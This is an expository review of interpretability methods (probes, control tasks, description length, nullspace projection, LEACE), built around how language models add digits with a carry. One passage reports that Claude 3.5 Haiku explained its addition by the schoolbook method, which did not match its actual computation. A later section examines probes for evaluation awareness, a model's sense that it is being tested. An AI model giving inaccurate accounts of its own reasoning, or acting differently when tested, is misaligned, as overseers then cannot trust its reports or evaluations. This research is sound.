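# Testing whether probes and causal abstractions explain a neural network faithfully

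## What it means for an explanation of a network to be faithful

An explanation of a neural network is faithful if it describes the computation the network performs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a network to explain how it computes its outputs. Its explanations often take the form of a simple algorithm in which the network computes one quantity and then uses it to compute the next. Researchers test such explanations with two families of methods, probes and causal abstraction. Probes are classifiers trained to read a quantity from the network's internal numbers. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. Researchers apply it by swapping some of the internal numbers between runs and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both methods can give a high score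 to an unfaithful explanation.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone who has a network's weights already has all the low-level causal facts about it. But a list of billions of multiplications gives a person no understanding, so a useful explanation has to simplify. The hard question is when a simplification is still true of the network and when it is a "just-so" story.

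### Hidden states, directions and subspaces

A language model splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or numbers) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position on its own. The layer adds the outputs of both to the list at every position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the result as a running sum, the "residual stream", to which every component contributes. A hidden state is the value of that list at one layer and one position.

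Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, but three are enough to show the geometry. Suppose the hidden state at the last token is (4, 2, 5) for one input and (−1, −3, 5) for another. A direction is a vector of length one, such as v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). How far a state lies along v is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, which is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 for the first input and −3 for the second. If this number is positive for every input of one kind and negative for every input of another, v separates the two kinds, even though the information is spread over two coordinates.

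A researcher can also edit a state along a direction. Subtracting 7v from (4, 2, 5) gives (−0.2, −3.6, 5), which has a value of −3 along v, the same as the second input. The edit leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. A subspace is the set of all combinations of one or more directions, such as the plane of the first two coordinates.

### The carry example

Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, completes "The sum of 27 and 64 is" with 91, and it gets about 99% of two-digit sums right. How? Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, examine the explanation that most people would offer first, the method taught in school:

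- Add the ones digits: 7 + 4 = 11.
- Add the tens digits: 2 + 6 = 8.
- Set a variable called the carry to 1 if the ones digits sum to more than 9, and to 0 otherwise. Here it is 1.
- Write the tens sum plus the carry, followed by the last digit of the ones sum: 91.

A high-level model is a small causal model, with named variables and rules, that someone proposes as the algorithm the network carries out. It predicts both the network's answer and how that answer should change if a variable is changed. In 18 + 11 = 29, for example, the ones digits sum to 9, so the carry is 0. If a researcher could copy that 0 into the computation of 27 + 64, where the carry is 1, and leave everything else alone, the answer should drop from 91 to 81.

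### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The network computes a carry" can mean any of the following:

1. The network's outputs match those of the high-level model.
2. A probe can read the carry from a hidden state.
3. Changing the hidden state, in the way that should change the carry, changes the answer to match.
4. The network normally gets its answers by computing a carry and using it.

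Only the last of these makes the explanation faithful, and none of the others guarantees it.

Matching a network's outputs is very little evidence that an explanation is faithful, because every correct method of addition gives the same sums. If a network's hidden state just before the answer holds only the total, then 27 + 64 and 50 + 41 produce the same state, since both equal 91. Only the first sum has a carry, so no probe could read the carry from that state.

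Some proposed accounts of how real models add do not involve a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the hidden state for a number is well described by a helix, which combines a component that grows with the number and circular components with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They propose that the network adds by combining two such helices, much as one adds hours on a clock face, and then reads off the result. The causal evidence is fairly strong. When they replaced the hidden state for one addend with its fitted helix, the score of the right answer rose by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real hidden state. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) proposes instead that models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. One neuron, for example,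 promotes the answers 250 to 259. A model could add correctly under any of these accounts.

A probe can also read a variable that doesn't determine the network's output. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems, and trained probes on its last layer. From the same hidden state, the probes could read the true carry, the correct digit and the digit the model was about to output, even when the two digits differed. In the researchers' account, the model does estimate a carry, but noisily, so the result doesn't rule out a role for carries. But it shows that a probe for the true carry may be reading something other than the value the network uses. In principle, a coordinate could even hold a perfect copy of the carry and have no effect on the output, because later layers multiply that coordinate by zero.

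Experiments that change the hidden state test the computation more directly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes one on a transformer for multiplication. It replaced the hidden state at the position where the network predicts a digit with the one from a problem with a different carry. For one column of the answer, the network gave the digit that fits the other carry 46% of the time when the swap was made after block 2, and 84% of the time when it was made after block 4. After block 4, swaps at other positions had almost no effect.

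Even so, a change to the hidden state can have the predicted effect without showing how the network normally gets its answers. Suppose some direction in a late layer lowers the answer by ten. Pushing the hidden state along it turns 91 into 81, however the network arrived at 91. This happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained a swap on Llama 3.1 8B that moved the tens digit as the carry explanation predicts, but deleting the subspace the swap used only lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%.

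A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), neither a learned carry subspace nor a direct transfer of short stretches of hidden states supported a simple causal account of the carry. The paper rightly cautions that this does not show the carry is absent. The interventions may have targeted the wrong place or assumed the wrong structure for the carry.

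### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. It can have either property without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

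Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using parallel paths, one that computes the rough size of the answer and another that computes its last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible, but it does not match what the researchers found inside the model.

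Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the distinction that human judgement of an explanation's quality should have no place in a test of faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would have to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests that rely on the correct answers to the task, because an explanation should cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes. They doubt that any simplified explanation will be faithful everywhere, so they call for measuring how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, and on given inputs.

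They observe that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. The carry example shows that this assumption can fail, because a network that adds by carrying digits and one that adds by rotating helices can agree on every sum.

Replacing human judgement with a measured score removes one source of error, but spurious alignments can still occur. In a spurious alignment, the match between a high-level model and a network passes the test even though the network does not compute the way the model describes. This causes harm when someone relies on the explanation for something the test did not cover.

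An explanation can fit every input it was tested on and still fail on new ones. Suppose a network tracks whether the last digit of the answer is smaller than the last digit of the first number, and an explanation says that it tracks the carry. For 27 + 64, the answer ends in 1, which is less than 7, and the carry is 1. The two quantities agree on every sum of two numbers, so no test on such sums could tell them apart by their values. But in 27 + 64 + 19, the ones digits sum to 20, so the carry is 2, a value that a yes-or-no quantity cannot take, and the explanation fails. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, raise the same worry about methods that learn where a network represents a variable. The variable may exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it, and a more powerful search overfits more easily.

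Faithfulness also matters when editing a model. An engineer who trusted the carry subspace in Llama 3.1 8B and deleted it to stop the model from carrying would have changed almost nothing. But even a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee control. Barez and colleagues note that a mechanism that researchers have located and confirmed by intervention may still not give reliable control of the behaviour, partly because other parts of a network can compensate for the altered part.

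### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of these tests require guessing how a network stores a variable. The usual guess is the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent features of their input as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its appeal to a 2013 observation that the step from "king" to "queen" in a language model's word vectors is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". They counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023.

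The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, that all features are directions, and a weak version, that some are. The weak version has a lot of support. Linear probes find directions for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and many other features, and pushing hidden states along these directions often changes the model's behaviour to match. Some features that don't seem to be directions turn out to be when researchers describe them differently. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for "black or white piece" reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99%.

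The strong version is in worse shape. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The counterexamples are of different kinds, though, and the difference matters for the tests:

- **Circles.** In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), the days of the week lie around a circle in the hidden states of the model Mistral 7B. No single direction holds the day, but a flat plane does, so a method that searches for linear subspaces can still find it.
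- **Onions.** Some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. No linear subspace isolates the position. As of August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in a pretrained large language model where a variable with a causal role was stored non-linearly.

A curve in the hidden states does not show that the network uses the curve. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examined the weekday circle and found little evidence that the arcs between neighbouring days mean anything, which suggests that the days form seven separate spokes. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B which of two numbers is larger. The numbers lay on a curve, but the model mostly relied on their positions along single directions. Other tasks may well use more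 of the curve's shape, as addition does according to the helix account.

If a search restricted to directions finds no carry, the network may not have one, or it may store the carry in a form that the search cannot detect. Allowing more flexible shapes makes the search more likely to find a variable that exists, but also more likely to produce a spurious alignment.

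## Probes and the controls on what they can show

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers trained probes on the hidden states of many networks and found that the probes could read out syntactic categories, semantic roles, sentence length and many other properties. Barez and colleagues say this work produced a rich catalogue of the information present in networks, but caution that deciding what its presence implies requires care. Most of the controls on probing came out of the debate over what it implies.

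### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B represents the carry. Each hidden state there is a list of 4,096 numbers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a few thousand addition prompts and save the hidden state h at the last token of each. The model's weights never change.
2. Label each state with the carry of its sum, y = 1 or y = 0. The labels come from the researcher's rule, not from anything the network did.
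3. Fit the probe. A linear probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where w is a list of 4,096 weights, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is small when the probe gives high probability to the right labels.
4. Score the probe on sums that it did not see in training.

The weights w, scaled to length one, are a direction as defined in the previous section. The probe predicts a carry when a state lies far enough along that direction. With more than two labels, the probe has one set of weights for each label. A multilayer probe is a small neural network, which can also detect patterns that no single direction separates.

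The fourth step matters because a linear probe can fit almost any labels, even random ones, when the hidden states have more coordinates than there are examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 visual concepts on 100 images each. Every probe classified its training images perfectly, but average accuracy on new images was 81%.

A high score on new sums shows that the probe can predict the carry from the hidden state. The network may have computed the carry, or the hidden state may contain only the input digits, 7 and 4, and the probe may be working out the carry itself. The probe may also be detecting a difference in how the prompts are written, for instance if the sums with a carry came from a worksheet that uses "plus" and the others from one that uses "+". Or it may be reading a correlated quantity, such as whether the answer's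 last digit is smaller than the first number's last digit.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) set out to measure how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads a word's hidden state and predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. Most words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe that can identify the word could do well by memorising each word's usual tag.

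To build the control task, they drew a random tag C(v) for each distinct word v and gave it to every occurrence of that word, whatever the sentence. The correct output for a sentence x₁, …, x_T is then C(x₁), …, C(x_T). A network has no reason to represent these arbitrary tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

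They ran both tasks on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from recurrent layers:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes scored almost the same on real tags. But the large multilayer probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, slightly lowered the large probe's selectivity, to 4.1. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a multilayer probe scored higher on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

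Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which could account for that layer's small lead in accuracy.

High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation of the probe's score. It doesn't show that the network computed the variable, because the probe can compute a simple rule itself. Suppose a hidden state holds the ones digits of two numbers being added, along two separate directions. A linear probe can add the digits and check whether the total exceeds 9, and this will work on new sums. The same probe would do badly if each pair of digits had a random label, so its selectivity for the carry would be high even if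 the network had never computed a carry.

Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model for the tag instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states contain nothing useful for predicting random labels, and that the whole control score must therefore come from the probe. Hidden states encode the word's identity, which is much of what a control task requires.

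Researchers later met the same capacity problem in the learned alignment maps of causal abstraction, and adapted control tasks to DAS.

### Description length

A different approach is to measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. How many bits must Alice send for Bob to reconstruct the labels? If they already share a probe p, the cost is

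L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ).

Sending a label takes one bit if the probe gives it probability ½, and about 0.015 bits if the probe gives it 0.99. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it to him. Voita and Titov compute this total in two ways.

The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ).

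Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term grows as training has to specify the weights more precisely, so a complicated probe takes more bits to describe.

The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without compression, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue up to the last block, S:

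L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ₌₁^{S−1} log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their hidden states).

The first block was 0.1% of the data, and the amount sent then roughly doubled at each step. If a probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, the later blocks take few bits to send.

Description length and accuracy differed most clearly on ELMo's bottom layer, which represents each word without its context. A large multilayer probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the control tags, so its selectivity was negative. The online code, however, took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the control tags. On the next layer up, it took 96 and 515. Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. When Voita and Titov repeated the bottom-layer test with ten probe designs, eight were more accurate on the control tags, but none gave the control tags a shorter description length.

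Scoring probes by code length removes most of the dependence on the choice of probe, which was a weakness of selectivity. But a short code only means that some simple pattern links the hidden states to the labels. That pattern could be the sum of two digits that the state already holds, or a difference in wording between two sets of prompts.

### If the input determines the answer, so do the hidden states

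Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea of restraining the probe. If the question is how much information a hidden state R holds about a property T, they argue, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. No one can compute H(T | R) exactly. A probe's average loss can only overestimate it, so every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why anyone should penalise memorisation, given that knowing a language involves a lot of it.

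Their next step undermines their own measure as well. Processing data can never add information about T. So the hidden states of BERT, a language model from 2018, hold at most as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence S does. But if no two sentences produce exactly the same hidden states, someone could in principle work backwards from the states to the sentence, which means they hold at least as much. Therefore

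I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S)).

The assumption is mild, at least if one ignores rounding, because two lists of continuous values almost never match exactly. The network imagined in the previous section would violate it, because its state held only the total. A real network probably keeps some trace of 27 and 64, and those two numbers determine the carry. A strong enough probe with enough data could then recover the carry from the prompt's hidden states at any layer, including the first, before the network has added anything.

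This makes probing pointless if the aim is to find out whether information is present. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a better question is how easily the information can be extracted, since the network's later layers can use only information they can extract. In 2020 they knew of almost no attempt to define ease of extraction rigorously. Description length is a reasonable candidate because it accounts for how hard the pattern is to find. Using linear probes is a cruder approach.

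Pimentel and colleagues replace the control task with a control function c, which deliberately strips something out of the hidden state, and they measure the gain:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

The experiments used a control function, c, that replaced each contextual state with a fixed vector for the word, so the gain was the information that context added. A multilingual version of BERT beat the fixed vectors on part-of-speech tags in only five of eleven languages. In English it gained 0.16 bits out of 3.61. On grammatical relations between words, the largest gain was 12%, also in English. In Turkish the estimated gain for part-of-speech tags was −0.13 bits, although the true gain can't be negative. The negative estimate comes from training probes on limited data, so even this approach's results depend on how easy the information is to learn.

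### Untrained networks and surface text

Another baseline is a network that has not learned the property being probed. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, and a linear probe on the output tagged 96.3% of words correctly. Probes on both trained layers scored within a percentage point of that, so accuracy alone gives little reason to credit their performance to ELMo's training on sentences. Description length separated trained and random layers more clearly. On a larger tagging dataset, Voita and Titov measured description lengths of 192 kilobits for the trained first layer and 294 for a random one, with accuracies of 97.8% and 95.7%. This baseline shows what information the trained weights add, but not whether the network uses it.

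A surface-text baseline is a classifier trained only on the words of the prompt, without using the network. It is essential when the two classes come from different sources. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. A probe that separates suspect questions from clean ones will use any difference between them, including topic and style if the clean ones are more recent. Braun therefore requires the two sets to be exchangeable, meaning that a reader could not tell from the text alone which set a question came from. The probe's result must also beat a null distribution, built by shuffling the labels and refitting the probe many times.

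The correction for surface differences is an estimate, and including its uncertainty raised the p-value of Braun's only nominally significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The corrected method also found nothing in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. The method may be too weak to detect a real trace, or there may be none.

### A probe that lost to its control

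*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how a control can reverse a finding. The paper studies directions that make a model perform a task when added to its hidden states. When the task was to name the usual colour of an object, adding such a direction to Llama 3.1 8B produced the right colour up to 48% of the time. The question is whether a probe could find the colour in the model's ordinary hidden states.

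Nadaf trained a multilayer probe to predict the colours of 85 objects from prompts, with eight wordings per object, and held out every prompt about a fifth of the objects. A prediction counted as correct if the right colour was among the probe's ten highest-scoring tokens. The probe was correct on 0.824 of the held-out prompts, but an identical probe trained on colours randomly reassigned among the objects scored 0.882. Selectivity, the real score minus the control score, was −0.059. Nadaf's rule required at least +0.05, so the result counted as null. The same thing happened on all six models in the study, with real scores of 0.82 to 0.88 and control scores of 0.88 to 0.99.

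This happened because there were only about eight colours and the probe had ten guesses. A probe that ignores the object and always lists the common colours will nearly always be right. Unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control, the test objects here never appear in training. The probe can't memorise their labels, so the control score measures how well it can do by guessing. The negative sign means little, since a fifth of 85 objects is 17 and the gap is about one object.

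Nadaf counts colour on Llama 3.1 8B among the cases that none of the decoders tried could detect. This null result is also weaker than it may seem, because guessing alone almost reaches the maximum score, which leaves very little room to detect colour if it is there. A stricter score, such as whether the probe's first choice is right, would be a better test. The same method gives convincing positives where guessing is hard. For an object's category, the probe on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 0.941 and its control scored 0.169.

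### Directions that follow something else

Shuffling labels breaks every link between the hidden states and the concept, including links through correlated features. A probe that relies on grass to detect horses would therefore pass a control task easily.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues built probes that were wrong in this way. Using ResNet50, an image classifier, they trained an ordinary linear probe for a concept such as "horse" on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They ran it on more images without horses and collected 50 that it misclassified as horses. They then trained a second probe with those false positives labelled as horses. Although none of its training images contained a horse, the second probe did nearly as well as the first on a test set of real horses and other images. Over all 148 concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% and the false-positive probes 74%, where chance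 is 50%.

So a probe can score well without any example of its concept. The paper also argues that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations, because the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. This second claim is less secure because the procedure picks images that score high along the first direction, which by itself makes the second direction more similar to the first.

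In language models, the unwanted feature may be the researcher's own phrasing. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes for evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that someone is testing it. Researchers usually compute the probe's direction by taking the average hidden state on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. They then score how well this direction separates new examples and compare the scores across models. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls as models get larger.

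Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairings, keeping the task text identical. On four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and model size ran from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the pairing. It was positive for 21 pairings and negative for 15. Changing only the ordinary-use wording, with the test announcement fixed, moved it from +0.94 to −0.82. Both published results lie inside this range. Each correlation covers only four models, but each pairing gave much the same slope on separate halves of the test items, which suggests that the correlations are not just noise.

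Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. Directions from the same wording but different items were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9995), while directions from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37. Adding test items therefore doesn't help much. Noël estimates that comparing models fairly takes about nine pairings, even under generous assumptions.

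The test items also differed in format. Most of the "testing" examples were multiple-choice questions, while the "deployment" examples were requests from real users. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Noël also adapted the control task to this method by randomly flipping the sign of each item's contribution to a published direction. This removes the direction's meaning but keeps the rest of the procedure the same. The meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

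None of this shows that models lack a representation of being tested. The variance figures come from four models in one family, and two other families showed the same pattern with different magnitudes. One of the two published scaling results also held after the only correction Noël could apply to it, which lowered its correlation from 0.600 to 0.561.

### Readable but not needed

Even if a probe passes all of these checks and the network does represent the property in an accessible form, the network may not need it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this by training networks on tasks for which the property was useless.

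In one experiment, networks were trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One set of networks was trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A second set was trained on the same amount of ordinary data, and both sets were then probed for tense. For a network that adds up word vectors, the probe scored 82.2% after past-tense training and 82.4% after ordinary training, where chance is 50%. Results were similar for recurrent networks, and for probes of whether the subject or object was singular or plural. The words that carried the property in the probe's test set did not appear in its training set, so memorisation does not explain the scores.

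Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the word-vector network from random vectors instead, its tense score on the full dataset fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. The score remained above chance, and on the smaller datasets it was still nearly the same whether or not tense varied in training (61.4% and 61.3%).

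They then replaced natural language with strings of letters. A recurrent network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. In half of the strings, they inserted the letter c at a random later position, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states kept less of this irrelevant information but did the task equally well, which suggests that networks retain some information simply because they have spare capacity.

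These were small networks, and the study left transformers to later work. The same gap appears in a more recent study of Qwen3-4B, in which Wen and colleagues' probes could read the correct digit even when the model got it wrong. Ravichander and colleagues propose suppressing the property and checking whether the network can still do its task. If it can, it did not need the property. Failure does not prove that it did, because the suppression may have damaged something else. More precise erasure methods have the same problem.

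## Removing a variable to test whether the network uses it

Ravichander and colleagues proposed turning probing into an experiment. A researcher trains a probe for the carry, deletes what the probe reads from the hidden state, runs the rest of the network on the edited state, and measures its accuracy on sums. Researchers usually treat a collapse in accuracy as evidence that the network needs the carry, and a small change as evidence that it doesn't. However, the deletion could damage something else, and both interpretations rest on the easily overlooked assumption that it removed the carry.

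### Deleting one direction

If ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, then deleting it from a hidden state h gives

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

The example in the first section had two states, (4, 2, 5) and (−1, −3, 5), with values of 4 and −3 along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Deleting that direction turns them into (1.6, −1.2, 5) and (0.8, −0.6, 5). Both now have a value of 0 along it, so the old probe gives the same output for both. But they still differ along (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is at right angles to the deleted direction. Their values there are 2 and 1. If the two kinds of input consistently differ in this way, a new probe can separate them as well as the old one did.

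Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates the problem with a two-coordinate example. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no variable y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe happens to use the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate with no loss. If the network's later layers use the deleted copy, accuracy collapses even though y is still present, and if they use the surviving copy, accuracy doesn't change even though the network depends on y. So neither result shows whether the network depends on y. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) had already raised the problem of duplicate copies, and proposed masking random coordinates while training the probe so that it learns to use all of them.

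Researchers still commonly remove a variable to test whether a network uses it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) deletes one direction to test whether it is "strictly necessary" for a model's choice of output language. It sets each state's value along the direction to the average rather than to zero, which is sensible because zero may be far from any value the network normally produces. But if the network stores a second copy of the same information elsewhere, this method leaves that copy intact.

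### Iterative nullspace projection and amnesic probing

One remedy is to keep deleting until no probe works. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call their version iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A probe's nullspace is the set of states for which its weights give zero, in other words everything at right angles to its directions. The procedure is:

1. Train a linear probe for the variable.
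2. Project every hidden state onto the probe's nullspace, which deletes all the directions it uses.
3. Train a new probe from scratch on the projected states. It has to find directions at right angles to the deleted ones.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label.

The result is a single projection that deletes a whole subspace. In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased words from female-biased ones fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds.

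In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to find out which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict words. They deleted a property from the hidden states just before word prediction and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions to see how much damage deleting any directions would cause. In a second control, they gave the correct labels for the deleted property back to the network and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

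Deleting information about coarse part-of-speech tags cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random deletion only cut it to 89.7%. Deleting information about where phrases begin slightly raised accuracy, to 94.2%, even though a probe could read phrase beginnings with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much deleting the property reduced BERT's accuracy.

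The results for larger sets of labels are much less clear. To remove the 41 labels for grammatical relations, INLP deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.3%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and random deletion did more damage than INLP. Their random control used 779 directions, more than the state has dimensions, so it probably deleted everything.

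INLP deletes far more than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every label. A linear probe's average loss is at least as high as it would be if each state were replaced by the average for its label. If those averages are all equal, the probe would then give the same output for every state, which is a constant guess. So it is enough to delete the directions in which the averages differ, and a yes-or-no variable has only one. In the two-copy example that direction is the diagonal (1, 1), and deleting it from (y, y) leaves (0, 0). Deleting a single direction is enough only if it is the one in which the averages differ, and a probe's weights don't necessarily point in that direction.

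The method named after the paper makes the smallest edit that equalises the averages:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average state, W rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the differences between the label averages, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. A simpler method, mean projection, deletes those differences without rescaling. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared all three on BERT. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in per cent after each deletion, with the matched random deletion in brackets:

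| Method | Grammatical relations | Fine part-of-speech tags | Coarse part-of-speech tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

BERT does seem to rely on these properties, then, but much less than the 2020 figures suggested.

### Refitting the probe

A researcher can check any deletion method by training a new probe on the edited states. Jiang ran this check on 60 small four-layer networks, from four training runs for each combination of five designs and three tasks. The designs included transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba, a newer design that keeps a running summary of its input. The networks learned to track one of three things: whether a string so far contains an odd number of 1s (parity), how a series of shuffles rearranges three objects,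 or how deeply brackets are nested.

Deleting the probe's direction barely changed how accurately a refitted probe could decode the variable. For bracket depth in a transformer, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting. For parity in Mamba, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 networks, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

The deletion's effects on task accuracy would have been misleading in both directions. On brackets, the transformer lost nearly a third of its accuracy although depth was still perfectly readable. On parity and shuffles, the networks lost at most 4.9%, which would normally count as evidence that they did not use the variable. Jiang then erased the full linear subspace with INLP and measured the relative drop, the share of above-chance accuracy that the network lost. In nine of the ten combinations of design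 and task, the drop was between 0.78 and 0.98, while erasing random subspaces of the same size caused a drop of at most 0.039.

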